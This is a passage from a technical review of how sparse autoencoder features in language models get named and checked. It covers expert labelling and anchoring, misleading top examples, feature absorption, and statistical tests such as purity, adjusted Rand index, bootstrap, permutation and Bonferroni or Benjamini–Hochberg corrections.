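Experts' complete labellings, at 0.37 to 0.41, barely beat the rule that uses scores alone, but the experts and the rule made different mistakes. The rule found only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and labelled 58% of them well-explained. The experts found 67% to 87% of the noisy features but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the rule. The experts' errors are preferable for a list of features with trustworthy names, because losing a good feature usually does less harm than relying on a meaningless one.

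### Reading the explanation first

The second expert, unlike the other two, habitually read the machine explanations before the passages. For one feature, the explanations converged on "missing". The expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanations. When the same feature came up again later in the session, the expert looked more closely and found the idea expressed in other words, such as "citation omitted". The expert reversed that verdict and those on two more features.

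Kim and colleagues attribute the three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first information one receives. The other experts formed their own hypothesis from the passages first and showed no such reversals. The first expert did turn to the explanations when stuck. For one feature with no obvious pattern, this expert took the idea "careful examination of records" from the explanations, checked it against the passages, and rejected it because several did not fit.

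Here the label made the reader too literal, and a good explanation was nearly lost. The usual worry is that a ready-made label will make a reader accept it too easily. That error would have been much harder to notice, because only rejected features got a second look. If the second expert also accepted bad explanations because of having read them first, those mistakes would not have shown up as reversals.

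Three reversals by one person can't establish how large the effect is. The experts differed in more than their reading order, and a proper test would randomize that order and give both groups the same features. The finding is still worth taking seriously because much of the work on SAE features now starts from a machine label. DECODE shows the best-scoring explanation above the passages during the pairwise comparisons, so all three experts saw a label from the start of that stage.

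The automated scores had much less influence. The first expert disregarded them, the second used them as a check but never changed a verdict because of one, and the third said they made little difference.

### Better conditions for judging

Kim and colleagues propose that a labelling system should make people examine the evidence before showing them the machine explanations. This takes almost no extra effort and would be sensible even if the anchoring effect were small. DECODE already placed the passages above the explanations for most of the work, but the second expert skipped ahead, so the system would have to hide the explanations until the reader had written something down.

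Because judges disagree mostly on borderline cases, a system could send only the uncertain features to a second expert. This would save a lot of reading, but it would miss confident mistakes. For example, a judge who has seen only recipes will be sure that "cooking" is the right label and won't ask for a second opinion. Sending the second expert a few randomly chosen features as well would help estimate how common such mistakes are.

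The remaining proposal is a shared codebook, like those used in qualitative social research. It describes each category in writing, with agreed examples, and the judges add to it whenever they resolve a disagreement. This addresses the differences in strictness, and it should be done before a classifier is used to extend the labels, since the classifier will copy whatever boundary the expert drew. However, a codebook will raise agreement more reliably than accuracy, because judges who have all learned the same mistaken rule will still have a high kappa.

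Some disagreement between judges comes from the evidence they are shown. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five PhD students a tool that showed the strongest token in a passage with only a few words on either side. Some students could not fully understand what a feature represented from such short snippets, and several asked to see the whole passage. Pasting a snippet back into the tool did not always reproduce the activation, because words outside the snippet had contributed to it. Longer passages would help, as would letting judges try their own sentences, which the third DECODE expert also asked for.

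Even good judges make some mistakes, which affect how to interpret a sample from a cluster. In a large cluster with 30% misfits, a reader who checks nine random members but wrongly accepts a quarter of the misfits has a 10% chance of finding none, compared with 4% for a perfect reader. Wrongly rejecting good members matters more. A reader who does this one time in ten will find at least one supposed misfit among nine members 61% of the time, even if the name fits the whole cluster. If only one member is rejected, a second person should therefore read that feature before the cluster is renamed.

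## How token lists and top examples mislead

Two careful readers can agree on a name and both be wrong, because the examples they both see can misrepresent the feature. Adding more judges doesn't help. The remedy depends on what is wrong with the examples, and researchers have found several faults.

### Text from a single source

Some of the clearest evidence comes from single neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They sorted large collections of sentences by how strongly each sentence activated the neuron. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what a particular song means. Those from Wikipedia opened with a date and described an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.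 Someone who saw only one of these lists could have confidently given the neuron a name that didn't fit the other two.

Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences, either those that most activated a neuron or random ones, without saying which. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 top sets for neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random sets. But the patterns depended on which collection the sentences came from, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections. Random directions in the activation space looked just as meaningful as neurons.

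The cause seems to be mostly geometric. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences from different collections lie in different regions. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so ten sentences from the edge of one region often resemble each other. The resemblance is real, but it comes from the sentences' shared location rather than from the neuron. Some annotators were also quick to see patterns. One reported an average of 1.6 per set of sentences, while another reported 0.56.

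SAE features should be less prone to this illusion than BERT neurons, which have some value on every sentence and so produce a top ten from any collection. An SAE feature is inactive on most text and may have no examples in a collection that lacks its subject. The risk is greater for features with broad triggers, which are active somewhere in almost any collection. For the invented cooking cluster, a second collection containing furniture manuals and restaurant reviews would have been enough to distinguish "cooking" from "instructions".

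### Only the strongest activations

Top examples can also be unusual text. Among the Quora questions, the 1% that lay farthest from the others took up 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. A single question about slang in a Dr. Dre song appeared in the lists of 56 of the 768 neurons. Someone reading several lists would keep seeing the same odd sentences. Removing these outliers did not make the illusion go away, so they are only part of the problem.

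Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at the whole range of activation. They divided the sentences into five bands by activation strength and checked whether each token became steadily more common or steadily less common from one band to the next. If the order of the bands were random, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron–token pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four collections, where chance would give fewer than one pair in ten million. So some neurons have a consistent relation to vocabulary. But the tokens that changed steadily for the most neurons included "can", "is" and "are", which a reader would be unlikely to pick out of a list of ten sentences.

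The theme of an SAE feature can also change with strength, as it does mildly for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Suppose that the strongest quarter of a feature's activations all come from recipes, but 40% of the weaker ones come from other instructions, such as how to put up a shelf. The top twenty examples would all suggest "cooking". The DECODE experts instead saw five passages from each of four bands of strength. Fifteen of those would be weaker activations, and the chance that all fifteen came from recipes is

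$$0.6^{15} \approx 0.0005$$

or about 1 in 2,000. Twenty passages drawn at random from all the activations would do nearly as well (about 1 in 1,250), but the bands also show where the theme changes. Neither method is good at finding rare exceptions. If only 5% of the weaker activations came from outside recipes, the fifteen passages would miss them 46% of the time.

Giving strong activations more weight is defensible. A feature adds its decoder vector in proportion to its activation, so a weak activation changes the reconstruction less and may be little more than noise. That would justify a name like "cooking, when strongly active", but people who use the name usually drop the qualification and treat any activation as a sign of cooking.

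### Words that accompany a concept

Language models often write "wait" when they are about to reconsider a step in their reasoning. If the examples for a feature that is active on "wait" all come from worked solutions, a reader might well name it "reconsidering". *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives "Please wait by the entrance" as a case where the word appears without any reconsidering, and a sentence about a blocked route, in which the speaker proposes going back to try another, as a case of reconsidering without the word.

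Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this kind of mistake occurs. Researchers had been finding "reasoning features" by looking for features that are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues repeated that procedure in 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset. They took each feature's highest activation in every passage and compared the averages for the two kinds of text:

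$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning text} - \text{mean on other text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The hundred highest-scoring features in each configuration became the candidates.

For each candidate, they then found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage, or replaced random words with them, and also tried short phrases. Although none of these changes turns a web page into reasoning, they raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration.

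That range includes effects as small as $d = 0.2$. In the main results, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the candidates. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by whichever method of inserting tokens had the most effect on it, which raises the shares slightly. They acknowledge that a feature that is active on an inserted "wait" could also be sensitive to reasoning. But even by the lower figures, a list of "reasoning features" chosen this way contains many that a few words can activate.

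For candidates that passed this test, Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. The model read each feature's top tokens and passages and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote text that had that pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the feature's top reasoning passages to keep the argument but change the wording. Non-reasoning text counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original passages, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that activation. The search ran for up to ten rounds.

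None of the 248 features examined proved to be a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Many were active on openings such as "Let's break down" or on formal phrasing such as "We are given". A human reader could plausibly mistake these for reasoning features, since such phrases fill the top examples and sound like reasoning.

The result of zero out of 248 partly reflects how strict the test is. To pass, a feature had to be active on reasoning in any wording and inactive on everything that merely resembles it, and the same model wrote the counterexamples and judged whether the feature passed. A determined search might find exceptions to nearly any name, so it would be useful to run the same search on features with simple, undisputed names. SAEs could also still contain information about reasoning, spread over many features.

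Ma and colleagues offer a reason why SAEs might favour the cue over the concept. Suppose reasoning text has one constant signal of size 1, say the direction for "wait", and another signal of the same total size that varies with the wording and is spread over a hundred directions. Each of those directions then has a typical value of about 0.1. The penalty on feature strength shrinks every value $x$ by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero:

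$$z = \text{sign}(x)\,\max\left(|x| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

With $\lambda/2 = 0.25$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.75. Most of the hundred small values disappear, and Ma and colleagues derive that at most 1.4% of that signal's energy (its squared size) survives. Their model is idealised, since it assumes the dictionary already contains exactly the right directions, and they present it as motivation for the experiments. It explains how training could produce a clean feature for "wait" and no single feature for reconsidering a step.

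Wang and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, removed the telltale words from passages in which a model backtracks, and tested whether the features could detect those passages. Two ordinary SAEs, which work token by token, detected under 5% of them. The SAE they propose, trained on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens, detected 66%. Because they were testing their own method, the size of the gap needs independent confirmation. But the result suggests that the model's activations do contain the information needed to detect backtracking, and that ordinary features mostly miss it once the telltale words are gone.

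They also examined a random sample of 1,000 features from an ordinary SAE and found that 17.2% had a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, could explain. If that figure is roughly right for other dictionaries, a reader unsure whether a feature represents a concept or a word should lean towards the word.

### When good answers are also finished answers

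Sometimes a feature responds to the shape of the whole text, which token lists hardly show. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected solutions a language model wrote during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores each attempt. They labelled 1,000 high-scoring attempts "good reasoning" and 1,000 low-scoring ones "bad reasoning", then trained a 16,384-feature SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for both sets.

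A small group of features seemed to separate the two sets well, with a silhouette score of 0.79. This score is near 1 when points lie much closer to their own set than to the other, and near 0 when the sets overlap. Someone who saw this separation and then read the top tokens of one feature in the group, which included "think", "formula" and "remember", could easily have named the group "good reasoning".

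The full dictionary, though, scored only 0.005. Nagilla and colleagues had picked the features because they separated the sets, so the 0.79 came largely from that selection. An SAE trained by other researchers on ordinary text scored 0.012 on the same attempts, and choosing its 50 most different features raised this only to 0.02.

The next test measured how well a simple classifier could tell good attempts from bad without access to the model's activations. The table gives the classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random good attempt above a random bad one. Guessing would score 0.5.

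| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or signs of a finished answer | 0.83 |
| Length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

The obvious difference is that good attempts were more often finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of good attempts and 69% of bad ones, and the median length was 1,211 words for good attempts and 453 for bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation is mostly about completeness.

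Their numbers support a slightly different conclusion. The score of 0.70 for structure has an uncertainty of ±0.20, and removing signs of a finished answer from the text barely lowered the score of 0.84, so other differences in wording must also distinguish the two sets. On attempts held out from training, the text classifier scored 0.75. These results come from single runs on small samples. But the controls show that one can tell "good" from "bad" quite well without knowing anything about the quality of the reasoning, so the name "good reasoning" is unsafe.

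### Exceptions that examples cannot show

Activating examples include only text where the feature is active, so they can show that a name is too narrow, but not that it also covers text where the feature is inactive. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that SAE training systematically produces these gaps in activation whenever one concept implies another.

Every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{w}$ its direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with one feature for each must activate both on "short", at a total strength of 2. It can do better by giving the second feature a decoder vector halfway between the two directions:

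$$\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w} = \sqrt{2} \times \frac{\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

One feature with a strength of about 1.41 now rebuilds the activation exactly, and the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive. Training penalises total strength, so it favours this solution. Chanin and colleagues call the effect feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

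An experiment with four artificial concepts confirmed the mechanism. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. In a second version of the data, one concept, present 5% of the time, occurred only together with another that was present 25% of the time. The feature for the more common concept was then inactive whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases where it should have been active.

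The same thing happens in real models. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085 is active on "short" instead, and on variants such as "SHORT". A reader would name the two features "starts with S" and "short", and every example would fit those names.

To check that feature 1085 had taken over the spelling information, Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set features to zero one at a time. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature before setting it to zero, the effect vanished. So the name "short" accurately describes when the feature is active, but leaves out part of what it does.

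*A is for Absorption* reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The paper's measure counts only cases in which the general feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place, so it probably misses some. The measure also doesn't work in the later layers of the model.

The "sta" and "state" features from the DECODE sessions may be another case. Feature 13143 looks simple when read alone, because "words that start with 'sta'" fits its examples, such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". The question of why it had no examples with "state" arose only when the expert saw it beside feature 13256, the one for "state". The expert concluded that feature 13143 covered every word starting with "sta" except "state", and that the boundary was arbitrary.

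That conclusion rests on eight passages for each feature, which is too few to establish an exception. If "state" made up a fifth of the words on which the first feature is active, eight random passages would still contain no example of it 17% of the time. The expert's reading is plausible because the neighbouring feature seems to fill exactly this gap. Running sentences containing "state" through the model would directly test whether feature 13143 fails to activate on that word. Zeroing feature 13256, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short", would then show whether it carries the spelling information.

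Reading one feature at a time misses such pairs because nothing in either set of examples is wrong. The reader would have to notice that one word, out of thousands of possible words, is absent. Comparing features with similar decoder vectors helps, but only if the two vectors are similar enough. The vector of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, and that of feature 6510 has about 0.6. If the two vectors have nothing else in common, their similarity to each other would be around 0.07. DECODE's default threshold is 0.40, so this pair would not have come up there.

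### One name for a whole cluster

Errors in reading individual features matter more when one name covers forty features. How much more depends on whether the errors are independent. The figures here are calculated rather than measured.

Suppose a reader interprets each feature correctly 80% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the majority reading of a three-feature cluster will be right about 90% of the time, so a cluster would be easier to name than a single feature. But narrow text and surface cues affect all the members in the same way. If the mistakes always occur together, the reader is still wrong 20% of the time after reading all three. Worse, three features that agree look like three pieces of evidence. The hundred candidate features in the work by Ma and colleagues were in effect such a cluster, named "reasoning", and in some configurations inserting tokens raised the activity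 of 90 of them.

False alarms add up even when they are independent. If each of forty "cooking" features is active on just 1% of the passages that have nothing to do with cooking, the share of those passages on which at least one member is active is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

Treating any active feature in the cluster as a sign of cooking would mislabel a third of unrelated passages, even though each feature alone activates on only 1% of them. Requiring several features to be active would reduce these errors but miss some passages about cooking.

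Clustering can also correct a labeling mistake. If features 13143 and 13256 are in the same cluster, the label "words that start with 'sta'" may be true of the cluster even though it is false of one feature and incomplete for the other. Clustering won't correct the mistake if it separates the two features, which it probably would if their similarity were as low as the estimate for the "short" pair.

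Rough names are still useful because they give researchers something to test. The name "cooking", for example, might lead a researcher to try a sentence about eggs that someone had already whisked. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any description of a feature as a hypothesis, and for their highest grade of evidence it must survive counterexamples and distinguish the feature from similar ones. Ma and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers keep using contrasts between kinds of text to find candidates, provided they test them afterwards.

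This defence works only if someone runs the test. Once a name is in a public database or a diagram, later users see it without the examples it came from, and it may anchor their own reading. It would help to store each cluster name with the text it came from, the range of activation strengths the reader saw, and the best rival name that nobody has ruled out.

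## Statistical tests of clusters and their names

A name that fits every cluster member a reader checks may still be uninformative, because it may also fit most of the dictionary. Finding out requires counting how many features the name fits, both inside and outside the cluster. Counting can also show whether a cluster would form again with another random seed, other settings or other text. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues published enough counts for others to redo the arithmetic, so their token-graph clusters are a good case to work through.

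### From tokens to purity

The researchers ran about 79,000 tokens of synthetic text through GPT-2 Small. The text came from templates for 13 kinds of writing, including Python, web addresses, e-mail headers and Japanese. For each of 2,048 features, they took up to 200 positions where the activation was above the feature's own median and collected the nearby tokens. The 30 most frequent of these became the nodes of a graph, and an edge joined any two that appeared together at least three times.

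To compare graphs, the method gives each node a number based on how often its token appears alongside the others. It replaces each number with a weighted average of the neighbours' numbers, repeats this step twice, and then counts how many of the final numbers fall into each of 64 ranges. K-means then groups features with similar counts into ten clusters.

These clusters were named using a rule, not by someone reading all their members. The rule labelled a token "symbolic" if more than half of its character count was punctuation, digits or spaces, "alphabetic" if more than half was unaccented letters, and otherwise "numeric" or "mixed". Each feature got the most common label among its 30 tokens. The character count includes each digit twice, as a symbol and as a number, so "42" is labelled numeric, but the same number with a space in front is labelled symbolic. GPT-2's tokens often start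 with a space, so "symbolic" covers much more than punctuation.

Purity is the share of features that carry the most common label of their own cluster:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} \max_y n_{c,y}$$

Here $N$ is the number of features and $n_{c,y}$ is the number in cluster $c$ with label $y$. Suppose one cluster has seven symbolic and three alphabetic features, and another has four symbolic and six alphabetic. Purity is (7 + 6) / 20 = 0.65, while the base rate of "symbolic", its share of all the features, is 11/20 = 0.55. Now suppose the second cluster has six symbolic and four alphabetic features instead. Purity is still 0.65, but the base rate rises to 13/20 = 0.65. The two are equal because both clusters now have a symbolic majority, so adding up the majorities counts all the symbolic features.

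### When purity equals the base rate

Clusters built from token graphs had a purity of 0.760, and clusters built from decoder vectors had 0.754. The decoder figure is probably just the base rate of "symbolic". Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues don't report the base rate, but their other results support this inference. None of the decoder clusters was mostly alphabetic, and purity within the symbolic ones was also 0.754. When they gave the graphs directed edges, every cluster was mostly symbolic with all ten random seeds, and purity was 0.754 every time. By the formula above, purity must equal the base rate when every cluster is mostly symbolic.

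If so, about 1,544 of the 2,048 features are symbolic, and putting every feature into a single cluster called "symbolic" would also score 0.754. The third row of the table shows clusters built from token histograms, which record how often each of a feature's 30 tokens appears.

| Clusters built from | Purity | Features that match their cluster's label | Gain over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
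| Decoder vectors | 0.754 | about 1,544 | 0 |
| Token graphs | 0.760 | about 1,556 | 12 |
| Token histograms | 0.854 | about 1,749 | 205 |

The graph clusters gain only 12 features, all from the one cluster where alphabetic features are the largest group. That cluster has 83 alphabetic features and, if the inferred base rate is right, about 71 symbolic ones.

Purity also hides differences between clusters that have the same majority label. These are four of the ten graph clusters:

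| Cluster | Features | Majority label | Share with that label | Share in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 289 | symbolic | 92.7% | 75.4% |
| 3 | 91 | symbolic | 79.1% | 75.4% |
| 9 | 159 | symbolic | 49.1% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 161 | alphabetic | 51.6% | at most 24.6% |

"Symbolic" fits most of cluster 3, but it would fit most of a random group of 91 features almost as well. The name is less suitable for cluster 9, which is called "symbolic" under the majority rule even though symbolic features are much rarer there than elsewhere. A better name would describe what the non-symbolic half of the cluster has in common. Cluster 8 has at least twice the usual share of alphabetic features, so the name "alphabetic" reflects a real difference, but it is wrong for nearly half of the members. A reader who sees only the names can't tell these cases apart, so reports should give the base rate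 next to every purity.

### Labels and clusters made from the same tokens

Token histograms have the largest gain, 205 features, but they have an advantage in this comparison because the labels come from the same 30 tokens as the histograms. If a feature's list is full of brackets and commas, those tokens lead to the label "symbolic" and also make its histogram resemble those of other features with many brackets and commas. Clusters built from decoder vectors lack this advantage because the vectors contain no tokens.

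This makes the comparison circular. It would favour token histograms even if decoder vectors grouped features by what they do in the model and histograms didn't. If the labels came from each feature's effect on the output, decoder vectors might well rank first. The graph clusters fall in between, since the method ignores which token each node represents but builds the graphs from the same windows of text.

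The same problem arises when a person names a cluster from token lists and then checks the name against those lists. A fair test needs labels from another source, such as new passages or a second person who hasn't seen how the clusters were formed. Labels for token-based clusters should preferably come from something other than tokens.

### Whether the clusters form again

To test stability, a researcher repeats the clustering and compares the results. The numbering of clusters is arbitrary, so the comparison uses pairs of features. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree, either by putting both features in the same cluster or by keeping them apart. As *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes, the index isn't corrected for chance. Two random divisions into ten equal clusters would agree on about 82% of pairs, mostly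 because each keeps most pairs apart. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{RI - E(RI)}{1 - E(RI)}$$

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a first run divides eight features into A–D and E–H, and a second run moves D into the other cluster. The runs agree on whether two features belong together for 21 of the 28 pairs, or 75%. Random clusterings with the same cluster sizes would agree on 50.5% of pairs on average, so moving one feature lowers the ARI from 1 to (0.75 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.49.

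The ARI between the graph clusters and the decoder clusters was 0.002, so the two clusterings agreed no more than random ones would, despite having nearly the same purity. Either could be a reasonable way to divide the features, but the dictionary evidently doesn't have one set of ten groups that any method would find.

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues ran several stability checks on the graph clusters, which differ a lot in how much they test. The first repeated k-means from ten random starting points. Purity averaged 0.757 with a standard deviation of 0.002, which puts the average gain over the base rate at about seven features instead of twelve. Everything before k-means stayed fixed, including the text, the graphs and the similarities, so the check only rules out an unlucky start for k-means.

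They also varied the limits on how often a feature must be active to be included. Purity barely changed, but the new limits also barely changed the sample. Two of the four alternatives kept all 2,048 features, and the strictest removed only 35.

A third check used new text, 600 snippets of generated Python, and gave an ARI of 0.944 with the original clustering. According to the description, the researchers kept the 2,030 features that were also active enough on the Python text and clustered them again using the original similarities, rather than rebuilding the graphs from the Python. The high ARI is therefore weak evidence that the clusters hold on new text, since leaving out 18 features was unlikely to change the clustering much.

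Changing how the graphs were built had a larger effect. Purity ranged from 0.655 to 0.812 across twelve combinations of window size, number of tokens and edge threshold. Purity can't fall below the base rate, so at most 65.5% of features were symbolic in the combination with the lowest purity. If the sample was the same, at least 200 features had lost that label, because a different window or list length changes which tokens the rule is applied to. Some of the variation in purity therefore comes from changes in the labels rather than the clusters, and purity can't separate the two.

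None of these checks involved retraining the SAE, which can replace many of its features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the small model Pythia-70m from three random starts. They called a feature stable if each of the other two dictionaries had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. With 64 features active per token, 64% of features were stable, compared with 56% at 128 active features and only 3% at 256. The matches weren't due to chance, since no feature reached 0.7 after the researchers randomly rotated the other dictionary. All the runs used the same text in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find.

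Features with close neighbours were more likely to recur than isolated ones, which Lim and colleagues hadn't expected. This is encouraging for dense clusters, but k-means also assigns scattered features to clusters, and a cluster made up largely of these may not reappear in the next training run.

Stability also has little to do with whether the name is right. In the cooking example, the same forty features could cluster together every time, and "instructions" would still fit them as well as "cooking". Among the graph clusters, for example, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues single out clusters 6 and 7 as code-like, because 33.1% and 32.5% of their top tokens are Python keywords, operators or brackets. But the average over all ten clusters is 31.6%, and the lowest is 29.4%. Keywords alone make up only 5.8% of the tokens in cluster 6, compared with 9.6% in the alphabetic cluster, perhaps because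 "for" and other keywords are also English words. Punctuation sets cluster 6 apart, so "punctuation" would be a safer name, however often the cluster reappeared.

### Bootstrap intervals and permutation tests

A bootstrap estimates how much a figure depends on the particular features in the sample. The researcher draws 2,048 features from the original 2,048 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates purity again. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues didn't calculate one and advise caution about small differences for that reason. If the clusters are held fixed, the published counts give an interval of roughly 0.741 to 0.778 for the purity of 0.760.

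This interval contains 0.754, but comparing the two figures directly is more informative because they come from the same features. The whole gain over the base rate is the difference between the 83 alphabetic and about 71 symbolic features in cluster 8. That difference has a standard error of about 12, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −12 to 36 features. The token histograms' lead is far too large to come from sampling error, though the circular labels could still explain it. Reclustering each bootstrap sample would probably widen the intervals.

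A permutation test answers a different question, namely whether the labels have anything to do with the clusters at all. The researcher keeps the clusters, shuffles the labels among the features and recalculates purity. If $b$ of $m$ shuffles give a purity at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The result for the graph clusters is predictable without running the test. Even the smallest cluster has 91 features, and a random sample of 91 would almost never contain fewer symbolic features than alphabetic ones. Every shuffle would therefore give 0.754, which is below the real value of 0.760, so 999 shuffles would give p = 0.001.

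The same gain of 12 features is highly significant in a permutation test but not significantly different from zero in a bootstrap. Both results are correct. Cluster 8 has many more alphabetic features than expected by chance, so the labels and clusters are certainly related. But this relation barely raises purity, because purity increases only when another label becomes more common than "symbolic" within a cluster. Reporting only the p-value would therefore make the clusters seem to match the labels much better than they do.

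In a permutation test, the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of shuffles or arrangements, however large the effect. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has 13 training runs for each design, and its test randomly splits the 26 pooled results into two groups of 13, which can be done in about 10.4 million ways. With three runs of each design, there would be only 20 ways, and a two-sided p-value could not fall below 0.1. This limit matters for SAEs because training is expensive and three seeds are common.

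Shuffling labels assumes that the clusters exist. Clustering algorithms also find groups in noise, so testing whether the features form clusters at all requires destroying the structure in the data and repeating the whole procedure. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026), a study of the knotted cords that the Inka used for records, ran the same clustering procedure on the real records and on 1,000 versions in which each measurement had been shuffled separately. The real clusters had a silhouette score of 0.062, while the shuffled data averaged 0.259, which means that the shuffled data formed better clusters by this measure.

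The khipu analysis also compared the records with data simulated from a bell-shaped distribution, and in that comparison the real clusters were weakly significant. This was probably because the real measurements contained many zeros, which the simulated data lacked. SAE activations are also mostly zeros, so comparing them with simple bell-shaped data would be just as misleading. A better comparison would preserve how often each feature is active and remove only the links between features.

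Some sets of features may have no clusters. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examines which concepts are active together in a vision model and finds a gradual pattern with no gaps between groups.

### Testing a name against its base rate

An enrichment test asks whether a label is more common in a cluster than in the dictionary as a whole. Biologists use the same test to find out what a set of genes has in common. Suppose a cluster has 50 members, 12 of them have the label "code", and 5% of all features have that label. A random group of 50 would contain 2.5 such features on average. The chance of 12 or more is

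$$\sum_{k=12}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{50-k} \approx 4.97\times10^{-6}$$

or about 5 in a million. The formula treats the members as independent draws. Counting exactly, without drawing any feature twice, gives about 4.7 in a million for a dictionary of 16,384 features, so the approximation is good enough.

That would be overwhelming evidence if the researcher had planned only this one test. But suppose the dictionary has 400 clusters and 30 possible labels, which makes 12,000 pairs of cluster and label. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 600 pairs would seem significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

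$$\frac{0.05}{12{,}000} \approx 4.17\times10^{-6}$$

The cluster narrowly fails the test by either calculation. A thirteenth "code" feature would have lowered the probability to 0.75 in a million, and the cluster would have passed easily. The result therefore depends on the label of a single feature, and the DECODE experts disagreed about roughly one feature in every three to five. Treating the threshold as a sharp line makes little sense when the labels are that uncertain.

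Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of even one false positive among all the tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, looks for the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

where $i$ is its rank and $m$ the number of tests, and accepts everything up to that point. For the second-smallest of 12,000 p-values, the limit is 8.3 in a million. The "code" cluster would therefore pass if just one other pair had a p-value below that limit. This is usually the better choice for labelling a whole dictionary, where a few wrong names are tolerable. For a single name that has to be right, Bonferroni is safer.

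Permutation can also correct for multiple comparisons. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this by comparing the largest effect over all features with the largest effect in each shuffle. For clusters, one would shuffle the labels, run all 12,000 tests and keep the smallest p-value each time. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this accounts for overlap between labels such as "code" and "Python", and it might well change the result in a borderline case like this one.

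All of these corrections require an accurate count of the tests. A researcher who browses 400 clusters, notices one that seems to be about code and tests only that one has in effect made many comparisons, even if they recorded only one.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built this kind of test into an automated system. The system divides prompts into groups, compares each feature's activations inside and outside every group with a rank-based test, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It then drops features whose effect is small, which is sensible because a large sample makes even trivial differences significant. But the system can also form the groups by clustering the same activations. A feature that helped form a group will then differ between that group and the rest, so the p-values are too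 small, and correcting for the number of tests does not fix this. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* gives the general rule that researchers should choose a test with one set of data and run it on another.

A simple comparison of rates is often more useful than a p-value. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) matches SAE features to clusters of tokens in context, and checks each match against 20 other clusters chosen at random. One feature was active on 93.3% of its own cluster and 4.3% of the others. These two rates make it clear that the match is strong and specific.

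The invented cluster does much worse by that standard. "Code" is almost five times as common there as in the dictionary, but 38 of the 50 members (76%) have some other label. Even if a thirteenth code feature had made the result significant, "code" would be the wrong name for most of the cluster. "Contains more code features than usual" is accurate but clumsy. The researcher should probably look at the 12 code features separately, since a finer clustering might put them in their own group.

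### Earlier tests and what people still judged by eye

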